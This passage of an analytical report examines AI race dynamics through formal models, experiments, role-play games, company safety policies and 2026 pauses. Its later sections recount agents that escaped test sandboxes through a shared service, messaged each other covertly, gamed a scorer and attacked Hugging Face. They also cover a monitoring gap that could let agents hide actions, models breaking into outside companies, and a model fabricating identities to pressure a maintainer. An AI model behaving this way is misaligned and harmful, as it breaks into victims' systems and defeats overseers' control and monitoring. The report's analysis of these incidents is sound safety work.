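The table applies their formulas to a race in which the loser gets nothing. The parameter *σ* measures uncertainty about the technology.

| Uncertainty (*σ*) | Leader's advantage | A joint pause can last if *C* is at least | A joint race can last if *C* is below |
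|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.7 |

With *σ* at 0.1, evenly matched states can race each other even if they think a catastrophe would be eight times as bad as a safe win is good. They can also keep a joint pause once *C* reaches 1.6. A follower 0.2 behind would break the pause unless *C* was at least 3.6, because it has more to gain by racing while the leader waits. Near-peer states therefore find it easier to maintain a pause, provided each trusts the other to keep to it.

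Greater uncertainty makes a pause possible at a lower *C*. Roussel and colleagues describe *σ* as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. In their formula, however, one of the two states always wins, so *σ* measures how much luck decides the race. It is the inverse of decisiveness, *m*, so a *σ* of 0.1 corresponds to an *m* of 10. Their result is therefore better evidence for the point about luck than about what states would do if superintelligence might be impossible.

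The study is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence. The study also argues that governments increasingly recognise the danger, citing opinion polls, international summits and new safety institutes. These are signs of concern, but they don't show that any government rates the harm from a catastrophe high enough to pause.

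### Whether a worse disaster makes competitors careful

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, states pause if they think a catastrophe would be bad enough. Tan argues that its size makes no difference once a race is under way. Suppose an AI system is worth *V* to whichever state deploys it first and nothing to the other. Deployment costs 10 and has an 80 per cent chance of being safe. If it isn't safe, each state loses 200. The state that deploys first can expect

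0.8 × *V* − 0.2 × 200 − 10,

and the other can expect −0.2 × 200. The loss from disaster is the same for both, so it cancels out of the comparison. Going first is better whenever 0.8 × *V* is more than 10, or *V* is above 12.5.

Deployment has a positive expected value only if *V* is above 62.5. Tan calls the range between 12.5 and 62.5 the suicide region, where a state deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. A worse disaster would enlarge this region. If the loss from disaster were 400 instead of 200, the upper limit would rise to 112.5 and the lower limit would stay at 12.5.

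The argument depends on the rival deploying if the state doesn't. If *V* is 40, deploying first is worth −18, following is worth −40, and nobody deploying is worth 0, so a state that expected its rival to wait would do better to wait too. Tan acknowledges that a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which both states choose before the race begins, allows lasting restraint if the expected harm is large enough. The disagreement is mainly about whether states can still choose together.

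More competitors make Tan's assumption more realistic. Suppose each rival has an independent 20 per cent chance of deploying if a state waits. With one rival, the expected payoff from waiting is −8, compared with −18 from deploying first, so the state does better to wait. With four rivals, the chance that at least one deploys is 59 per cent, which lowers the expected payoff from waiting to about −24, so the state does better to deploy first.

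A competitor that thinks it is more careful than its rivals has another reason to hurry. If it gives its own system an 80 per cent chance of being safe and a rival's only 70 per cent, following is worth −60. Deploying first would be worth −50 even if the AI had no value, so the competitor would still go first. In this case, a larger potential disaster gives it more reason to go first. Tan attributes this reasoning to the heads of several AI companies.

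Tan also expects that a limited disaster, often called a warning shot, would not stop a race. In the example, however, a warning shot that cut the estimated chance of a safe deployment from 80 to 40 per cent would raise the lower limit of the suicide region from 12.5 to 25. Some systems that states would otherwise have rushed to deploy would then not be worth rushing.

Safety research can increase the risk of disaster. In one example from Stafford and colleagues, a weaker version of the technology has a 5 per cent chance of causing disaster each time a state deploys it. If the most powerful version has a risk above about 20 per cent, evenly matched states can settle for the weaker one. If research cut the powerful version's risk to 16 per cent, both states would switch to it, and the risk from each deployment would rise from 5 to 16 per cent. Further improvements would lower the risk again.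 Bitter rivals are less likely to have this problem because they tend to use the most powerful version already.

### Deals and penalties

A penalty would not cancel out if it fell only on the state or company that deployed first. Tan proposes that developers put up a large deposit, which they would lose if they deployed without independent safety certification. In the example with a shared loss of 200, adding a private loss of 100 in the event of failure would raise the lower limit from 12.5 to 37.5. A private loss of 400 would raise it to 112.5, where the expected benefit covers the expected harm to both competitors. No company could post a deposit that covered a global catastrophe, but smaller deposits could discourage developers from rushing in ways that risk survivable accidents. A government could impose such a rule on its own companies, but rival states would first have to agree on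 who would hold their deposits.

Sharing the benefits would weaken the motive to go first. If the follower received a quarter of them, the lower limit would rise to 25, and if it received half, neither side would gain by rushing. States would have trouble enforcing this arrangement, because a winner with a decisive strategic advantage could refuse to share.

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, another preliminary draft, propose that the leading state keep sharing its older discoveries in exchange for the lagging state no longer trying to reach the most powerful kind of AI. If the leader stopped sharing or the laggard resumed research, the race would restart. This arrangement can work where cash payments fail, because a leader that only paid cash would keep pulling ahead until the laggard was no longer a threat, and would then stop paying. Shared technology keeps the laggard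 close enough to restart the race.

The agreement works only under some conditions. In an example with high stakes, it holds when the laggard is two discoveries behind. At one discovery behind, the laggard would rather race, and at three, the leader has so little to fear that it would stop sharing. When Stafford and Trager make losing less harmful, the leader prefers not to share at any distance. In some cases the agreement can survive even if the leader can't check whether the laggard is doing secret research, because the laggard would gain too little from that research to make it worth the cost and danger.

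Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so. They acknowledge that alliances also discouraged countries from building them, and that some research links civilian nuclear assistance to more weapons programmes. The treaty clearly separated nuclear states from the rest, whereas near-peer AI developers may each expect to be the leader soon.

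### When the lead keeps changing

The models differ in ways that affect how well they fit a contest in which first place changes every few weeks.

| Model | Competitors | What they choose | Rewards | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Any number of teams | Safety level | One prize | One |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Two states | Safety level | One prize, partly decided by luck | One |
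| Stafford and colleagues | Two states | Which version to deploy, or waiting | One prize | Many |
| Stafford and Trager | Two states | Research and sharing | Regular benefits and one large prize | Many |
| Roussel and colleagues | Two states | Racing or pausing | One prize, partly decided by luck | One |
| Tan | Two states | Whether to deploy first | One prize, which they could share | One deployment |

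These models all include a final or very large prize, which the weekly contest for first place does not offer. A company that loses the lead in October can regain it in December. Enmity is lower when losing matters less. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, with a decisiveness of 10, two equal competitors choose 20 per cent safety when enmity is 1 but full safety when it is 0.2 or less. By this reasoning, companies should not risk a disaster that would ruin them all for a lead of a few weeks.

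The models assume that a disaster harms every competitor equally, but much of the harm from a smaller accident falls on people outside the company. Suppose an early release earns a company 5 and adds one percentage point to the chance of an accident that would do 2,000 of harm in the same units. The expected harm is 20, but a company that would bear only a tenth of it expects to lose 2, which is less than the 5 it gains, so it releases early. It could make the same choice every few weeks, even though the lead it gains each time is worth little.

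The single-winner models also leave out harm from the losers' systems. Near-peer developers all release their models, so each can cause accidents even if it is behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that races are more dangerous when the loser's safety matters more. In the earlier example of two equal states with enmity of 1 and a decisiveness of 4, each chooses 50 per cent safety if only the winner's system can cause a disaster. If half the danger comes from the loser's system, each chooses 25 per cent, because its own safety effort protects its prize less but slows it down just as much.

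Frequent contests do give competitors a chance to respond when one of them cuts safety. Suppose each of two companies earns 10 a round if both are careful and 6 if both rush, while one that rushes alone earns 15. If rushing once would make the other company rush in every later round, care is worthwhile as long as the chance of another round is at least

(15 − 10) / (15 − 6) = 5/9,

or about 56 per cent. Restraint of this kind requires each company to notice when the other has cut safety. A rival's release date is public, but the tests it skipped usually aren't. With several companies, one that rushes can also set off all the others, including those that had been careful.

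Enmity is harmful in most of these models, with or without a fixed leader. The sharing agreement depends on a fixed leader, so it suits today's leading American companies poorly, though it might suit two states whose relative positions changed more slowly. Parity is extremely dangerous only when the prize is great and luck matters little. Frequent changes in first place don't rule out such a contest later. If developers believed that one of the next few releases would settle the competition permanently, they would have much less reason to fear retaliation in later rounds.

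## How people and developers have behaved under competition

Formal models show when a competitor would gain by cutting safety, but people don't always choose what benefits them most. Evidence of how they behave comes from an online experiment, role-playing exercises and AI companies, which had to decide several times in 2026 whether to slow down. As in the models, stability here means no competitor gains by cutting safety.

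### An experiment with pairs of players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired strangers online and had each play a company racing to develop a technology. In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe development also had a higher immediate payoff, whatever the rival did. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

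A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. For someone who chose unsafe development in *n* of *T* rounds, the chance of this was

*m* × *n* / *T*,

where *m* was a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Losing players faced no such risk.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful when the risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. They also expected a player's taste for gambling, measured in a separate task, to affect the choice. Neither prediction held. In the main analysis of 338 people, players chose unsafe development about 56 per cent of the time at both levels of risk.

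In the 10 per cent version, which the researchers added later, the figure was higher, at 64 per cent. (A caption in the paper reverses this difference.) The lower risk may not be the reason, because the researchers ran the versions at different times, and South Africans made up 69 per cent of the players at 10 per cent risk but only 23 per cent at 60 per cent.

The payoffs may explain why so many people accepted a risk of up to 90 per cent. In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always chose safe development could each expect 59 units, while two who always chose unsafe development could each expect only 6.8. But a player who chose unsafe development just once, against a rival who always chose safe development, would win the whole prize with a 10 per cent risk of losing it, and could expect about 99 units. When a lead of half a step decides the race, each player has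 a strong reason to be slightly less careful than the other, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for patterns they had not predicted. Players who had just chosen safe development had nearly twice the odds of switching to unsafe if their rival had just been unsafe. Some of this difference may come from pairs that were reckless from the start. In a second analysis, which allowed each pair its own baseline, the odds were only about a third higher, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

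The evidence that falling behind makes people careless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe development, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After making an unsafe choice, however, players tended to be more likely to make another if they were ahead. Unsafe choices also put people ahead, so it is hard to separate the effect of a player's position from the effect of the habits that led to it.

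The researchers also simulated a population whose members copy strategies that earn more. If members copy success reliably, the winning strategy at 10 per cent risk is to be unsafe every time. At 60 per cent, it is to start unsafe and then repeat the rival's last choice, and at 90 per cent, to start safe and then do the same. However, the simulation fits the experiment best when members pay little attention to earnings. In that version, a member comparing two strategies would switch to one that earned 50 units more only 62 per cent of the time. The good fit is therefore weak evidence that the experiment's players followed the simulated strategies.

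A game like this can show whether people match each other's carelessness when they have only their own money to lose, but not whether competition made them careless, because every version had a rival and the same prize. It is also a poor guide to how strongly an AI company would react. Managers with billions of dollars at stake answer to boards, investors and courts. The players saw each other's choices after every round, whereas developers rarely know which tests a rival has skipped. With only two players, nobody had to work out which rival to respond to.

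The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk. Much of the harm from an AI accident would fall on outsiders, which would probably make carelessness more tempting than it was in the experiment. The Future of Life Institute helped fund the work.

### Role-playing exercises

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. On its turn, a team chooses two policy actions and divides up its research effort, and it can keep either secret. The teams try to build "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys such a system,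 a dice roll helps decide whether it is safe.

No team delayed this final deployment because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered the choice in almost every game. Ignorance doesn't explain this, since most of the players in at least ten games worked in AI development or governance. When they played companies, they told governments how important safety was while putting most of their research into capability. They left safety work until near the end or tried to get governments to pay for it.

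In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or to build the final system together, the facilitator asked each team in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with a large research programme defected. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader. Several teams often finished on the same turn, and one unsafe system was enough to spoil the outcome for everyone.

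Games went better when teams paused before reaching the most advanced systems, or when governments built trust early and backed their agreement with strict verification. Teams playing companies were generally less responsible than those playing either government. But most players came from Europe and North America, so the games are weak evidence of how Chinese officials would behave.

Three of the paper's four authors helped create the game, ran the sessions and supplied the observations. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games, so they describe most patterns with words like "often" rather than counts. They also designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, which makes it unsurprising that companies did race ahead.

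The format may also explain why no team delayed deployment. On the last turn, teams had no later turn in which to benefit from waiting or be harmed by deploying too soon. Companies normally expect to stay in business and meet the same rivals again, which gives them a reason for restraint that the teams lacked.

The exercises are more useful for revealing possibilities that planners might overlook than for estimating their likelihood. For example, players often discovered late in the game that a rival had stolen their models or research secrets, so years of careful work no longer gave them any control over the outcome.

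### Safety rules that depend on rivals

AI developers write policies in advance for handling dangerous capabilities. These policies may contain competitor clauses, which let a company relax its safeguards if others do. Miles Brundage cites three such clauses in Kreps and colleagues. OpenAI's 2025 clause required the company to first confirm that the risks had really changed and to announce the adjustment publicly. These policies are still changing, and Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its own.

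An example shows the reasoning behind such clauses. Suppose five developers each have a similar AI system, with a 2 per cent chance of causing a serious accident with full safeguards and a 4 per cent chance without them. If four developers have dropped their safeguards, the chance of at least one accident is 16.8 per cent when the fifth keeps its own and 18.5 per cent when it doesn't. The fifth developer bears the full cost of its safeguards but hardly reduces the total risk. If all five kept their safeguards, the chance would be 9.6 per cent.

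In principle, a competitor clause could help keep everyone careful, because a company that expected rivals to respond in kind would gain less by cutting safety. But a company could misjudge its rivals. If it has four careful rivals, and a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that any one of them has cut corners, it will wrongly suspect at least one of them 34 per cent of the time. If it then relaxes its own safeguards, the others have a real reason to follow. Much of the harm from such retaliation also falls on the public.

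Brundage thinks companies were already cutting corners by 2025. They typically gave outside testers between a few days and a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held back finished models for many months. He accepts that better procedures explain part of the change, but argues that if they explained all of it, companies would also have fixed more known or easily found faults before release. His examples include a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had to withdraw because it flattered users too much. This evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive, because by 2025 the models could do more and had far more users, so more faults would have come to light even with equally thorough testing.

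Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company considers necessary as its models become more capable. Earlier versions promised to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate, but version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

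There is a reasonable argument for a developer to pause only when it has a significant lead, since a voluntary pause, like sabotage of a single developer, barely delays progress at the frontier when a rival is close behind. But near-peer developers rarely have such a lead. In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were level on Epoch AI's index, so the rule would not have required either to pause. If every developer adopted it, none would have to pause until one had pulled ahead. If each developer instead promised to pause if the others did, equally advanced developers could stop together, provided that each could check that the others had stopped.

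### Pauses and promises in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work in 2026 despite competition. The table lists the main acts of restraint that year and how much each depended on rivals' actions.

| Step | Did it depend on rivals? | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training, August | No | Little beyond OpenAI's own account |
| Anthropic pauses its riskier training, August | No | Little beyond Anthropic's own account |
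| OpenAI pauses frontier training, 20 September to 1 October | No | Little beyond OpenAI's own account |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | No | That the model was not on sale |
| Anthropic promises to admit outside evaluators, September | No | Whether the evaluators are in place |
| OpenAI makes a similar promise, September | It followed Anthropic's | Whether the evaluators are in place |
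| White House accord, 29 September | Six companies signed together | Whether each company appoints an auditor |

OpenAI paused training in August after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Profile.ru's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности* reports that OpenAI stopped training powerful models for two weeks. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer but continued smaller ones to test the models' behaviour and its new protections. It says it restarted the large run on 28 August. At the end of that month, Anthropic reported that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks after its models broke into other organisations' systems during tests.

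The September pause was broader. After a research model gained limited access to the internet, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents found several, which led to software patches and tighter network restrictions. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October.

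These pauses show that a company will stop for a while even when its rivals have promised nothing, but not that it would give up much to do so. At 15 points a year on Epoch AI's index, 11 days of progress is less than half a point, and the uncertainty around each model's score is several points. The companies were also responding to misbehaviour by their own models, which exposed them to lawsuits, investigations and embarrassed customers. They would have less reason to stop for dangers that fall mainly on other people.

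A lasting safety measure can delay a developer more than a short pause would. Profile.ru reports OpenAI's estimate that monitoring takes extra computing power equal to about 20 per cent of what the monitored models use. If a developer with a fixed budget monitored all its computing in this way, it would have about 17 per cent less computing power for everything else. With training efficiency tripling every year, that would set it back about two months. OpenAI's actual delay is probably shorter, because it concentrates the monitoring on its most powerful models.

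Rivals would also have struggled to match OpenAI's actions, because they learned too little about them and learned it too late. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened. A competitor that had slowed down in response could have stayed slow for weeks after OpenAI resumed training.

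Outside scrutiny was also incomplete. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, disclosed weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a trial review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it had in use, but they had not verified the fixes.

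Shelving the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra may have cost OpenAI more, but its customers could buy the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

On 12 September, between OpenAI's two pauses, Dario Amodei proposed a more collective approach in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace, and for governments to cooperate globally. Anthropic unilaterally committed to the first. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match that commitment, according to the news agency ANI. Elon Musk posted that Amodei was right.

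The promise that OpenAI matched would make the companies easier to observe but would not itself slow them down. It could make a later slowdown easier, since a company is more likely to wait if it can confirm that its rivals are waiting too. For that to work, the evaluators would have to be free to tell other companies at least whether a pause was still in force.

Three days later, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. His example supports the view that companies can restrain themselves, at least when releasing a faulty product would hurt them. It is weaker evidence that they would do so when others would bear most of the risk.

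On 29 September, President Trump signed a White House accord on superintelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each company is to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. On 4 October, Trump chose Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported. An auditor could discover that a company had broken its own rules, but auditing alone would not stop the company from loosening them to keep up with a rival. No Chinese developer signed, so the accord also does nothing to reassure American companies about their foreign competitors.

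### A standards cartel

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in Kreps and colleagues, propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would set common standards and penalise members that broke them. Its purpose would be to keep military AI recognisably different from civilian AI, not to slow AI development. States could then observe each other's weapons and perhaps agree to limit some of them later.

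Members might have to put a verifiable digital mark in military systems, run them on special hardware or develop them on isolated networks. They might also have to make the systems' reasoning open to human inspection. Regular audits would check compliance. Vaynman and Volpe doubt that the United States could impose such standards alone, because AI development is too widespread. They also think an agreement between the United States and China would not be enough, since other states and private companies matter too much.

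Companies would join for commercial reasons, since governments might pay more for systems that met the standards, shut other suppliers out of valuable markets and help pay for compliance. Vaynman and Volpe model this arrangement on the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their exports of civilian nuclear technology and restrict sales to outsiders. India could not buy sensitive technology from them until the group granted it a disputed exemption in 2008.

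The same method could enforce safety standards, though Vaynman and Volpe designed it for another purpose. It would avoid the main defect of competitor clauses, which respond to one company's carelessness by allowing more of it. A cartel could instead expel the offender while everyone else kept their safeguards. If breaking the rules is worth *G* to a company, membership is worth *M* and the chance of detection is *d*, cheating pays when

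*G* > *d* × *M*.

With *G* at 5 and *M* at 20, a detection rate above 25 per cent would deter cheating. If a breakthrough raised *G* to 25, even certain detection would not deter it.

Vaynman and Volpe accept a similar limit. Their cartel could work only if no member could keep a secret advantage for long and members gained relatively little by cheating. Leads in recent years have been short, which fits these conditions fairly well. A sudden acceleration in AI research would break them, so the cartel would be most likely to fail when the incentive to cut back on safety was greatest.

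Detection would be difficult even before then. A digital mark can identify a military system, but a cheat would leave it out, so an unmarked system isn't necessarily civilian. Auditors would have to look for unmarked systems, which again risks exposing commercial and military secrets. Violations of safety standards would be hard to detect too, since a company could pass an audit of its public models while taking risks with those it kept in-house.

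A cartel of market leaders could also use its rules to keep out new competitors. Vaynman and Volpe recognise that governance arrangements that look responsible may entrench the companies already ahead. Expulsion would be a weak threat against a supplier that a government couldn't quickly do without, as the American ban on Anthropic showed.

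## Accidents when many developers work in parallel

Several developers will together have accidents more often than one would alone, even if competition makes none of them careless. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all broke into other organisations' computers during security tests. Researchers can check older theories of accidents against these cases.

### Independent and shared failures

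Suppose *n* developers each have a probability *p* of causing an accident in a given year, and one developer's accident makes another's neither more nor less likely. The chance of at least one accident is then

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p* is 5 per cent, the chance of at least one accident in a year is about 10 per cent with two developers and 26 per cent with six. Over three years, the chance with six developers is 60 per cent. The 5 per cent is only an illustration, because nobody has enough data to estimate the real figure. To bring the yearly risk from six developers down to the 5 per cent posed by one, each would have to reduce its own risk to about 0.85 per cent.

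Accidents are not independent when developers rely on the same component, method or supplier. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when a shared cause makes several systems fail together. In the table below, each of six developers still has a 5 per cent yearly risk, but some or all of that risk comes from a single fault that would affect all six.

| Share of the risk that comes from a common cause | At least one developer has an accident | Two or more do | All six do |
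|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 3.3% | About 1 in 64 million |
| Half | 17% | 3.4% | 2.5% |
| All | 5% | 5% | 5% |

In every row, an average of 0.3 developers a year have an accident. A shared fault groups the same average number of accidents into fewer, larger events. This is worse if society can cope with one developer's accident but not with six at once. But if a single accident would be catastrophic, a shared fault is less dangerous than separate faults, because more years pass without any accident.

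### Why careful organisations still have accidents

In *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg consider several well-meaning people who must each judge whether an action would do more good than harm. If any of them can act alone, the one who acts will usually be whoever most overestimates the benefits.

Suppose releasing a model would do a net harm of 1 unit, and each developer's estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. A single developer has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that the release is worthwhile. With six developers, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 65 per cent. If a release needed the approval of four of the six, the chance would be below 1 per cent. Bostrom and his co-authors therefore advise people in this position to give weight to the others' judgement.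 By their argument, harmful AI releases will tend to come from whichever developer is most optimistic about the risks.

After studying the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, small faults can combine in ways that nobody foresaw. Tight coupling means that each failure leads to the next too quickly for people to intervene. Perrow also warned that extra safety devices could add to the complexity. If frontier AI is such a system, its accidents will probably come from combinations of faults that seemed harmless separately, and better management will probably do little to prevent them.

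Scott Sagan, a political scientist, compared Perrow's theory with a more optimistic one in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. There had never been an accidental nuclear explosion, but he found many near-misses. One night during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing a fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm at bases across the region. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring instead triggered the order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and someone had to drive out to stop them.

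Sagan also found that the armed forces learned less from such incidents than they could have. People concealed embarrassing mistakes, and officials treated near-misses as evidence that the safeguards worked. If AI companies behave similarly, early warnings will often fail to reach the people in charge, and the public will hear about close calls long after they happen, in reassuring terms.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

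The largest of the 2026 accidents happened in July, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces it mainly to a research model the company never intended to release. Each agent (a copy of a model working on one task) was supposed to run alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no internet access. But the agents could install software through a shared internal service, and they discovered that they could also use this service to exchange messages and reach the internet.

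METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with Redwood Research, reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data.

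The attack began with tasks that many of the agents could not complete. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce correct answers without doing the work. But after reading a paper about the test, they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, although OpenAI (2026) had reported in its first statement, on 21 July, that the models were trying to get the solutions to the test. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

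The warning signs went back two months. On 12 May, during training, an agent left the first known message on the shared service. Later that month, an OpenAI team noticed messages and forbidden internet access. The managers who handled the service's outage in early July didn't know about the messages or didn't realise what they meant. Engineers rebuilt the service, which incidentally erased the messages, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had set up a new message board.

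Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's own security alert came three days later. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that they were already cancelled. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

OpenAI believes that its system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but it was not running the system on these tests. METR and Redwood could not check this claim because their agreement with OpenAI excluded assessing how well its safeguards work.

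### Four developers and one contractor

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how staff searched the records of 141,006 test runs and found six, across three incidents, in which Claude had broken into real organisations. The review began on 23 July, and staff had identified all three incidents by the next day.

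Four of the six runs involved Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked a company whose web address matched the name of a fictional target. It reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran in about an hour. One of these systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems. In the sixth run, an unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the company as real, whereas Opus 4.7 had continued.

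Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that provided the test environments. The earliest incident happened in April, about three months before anyone noticed. Anthropic published its findings on 30 July, and the two victims it had reached by then had not detected the intrusions either.

Irregular also tests models for Anthropic's competitors. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI and Meta had compromised outside organisations during tests with the firm. These cases are separate from the attack on Hugging Face. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that Meta's model changed another company's internal systems, but Meta has not named the company or explained what the model changed.

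During a cybersecurity test in May, Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems, once by guessing a password and twice by using login details it found online. The cybersecurity firm Irregular informed the developers involved in late July. Google confirmed the incidents on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported them, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google thought an earlier announcement was unnecessary because Gemini had stopped before doing more damage, which Google took to mean that its safety checks had worked.

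| Developer | Outside systems affected | When it happened | Who discovered it | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face and accounts on four other services | 8 to 13 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| Anthropic | Three organisations, plus others that ran the package | April onwards | Anthropic, by reviewing its records | 30 July |
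| Meta | One company | Not disclosed | Irregular told the affected developers in late July | Early August |
| Google | Three companies | May | Irregular told the affected developers in late July | 18 September |

In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular attributes the later disclosures to the same underlying issue that Anthropic had already made public, and denies that they were materially separate incidents. Irregular had invented a company name for one test scenario without realising that it matched a real web address. A critic quoted by The Record objected that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident." The distinction matters to the victims, since fixing one scenario does not repair the damage from several break-ins. The matching name also can't explain all three of Anthropic's incidents, which came from different scenarios but all involved an unintended internet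 connection.

If the five leading American developers each had an independent 5 per cent chance of such an incident in a year, four or more would have one in the same year about once in 33,000 years. Even if the real risk was much higher, the shared contractor is an obvious reason why so many developers had similar incidents. It is also why Irregular could warn several of them at once and fix the fault for all.

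Large numbers of tests made these rare failures likely. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, a developer would have a 4 per cent chance of at least one break-in in 1,000 runs and a 99 per cent chance in 100,000. This calculation treats the runs as independent, but four of Anthropic's six involved the same scenario, so break-ins would come in clusters.

Short deadlines may have contributed too. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation. Its monitors also have trouble telling real attacks from the simulated ones it asks models to carry out. However, no published investigation tests whether a developer with fewer rivals would have allowed more time or prevented the mistakes.

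Developers and governments have disclosed more cases since October. India's cybersecurity agency announced on 15 October that AI models being tested had broken into Indian organisations and read confidential records. Geo News' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms' live systems, says govt* (2026) reports that none of the organisations had noticed and that the agency learned of the incidents from the AI companies.

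The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) lists two more cases involving Anthropic. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, which the website marked as spam. On 23 October, Anthropic published a review of a UK AI Security Institute test in which Mythos 5 had created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into accepting malware. Anthropic found it very hard to steer the model away from the attack, even after telling it that real people were involved. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so correcting Irregular's settings would not have prevented this case.

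### How well the theories fit

Perrow's account of complexity describes the attack on Hugging Face well. It took a combination of an impossible test, a shared software service, a misunderstood scoring rule and a lack of monitoring to cause the attack. The attack also began in a test designed to make AI safer, which fits his warning about safety devices.

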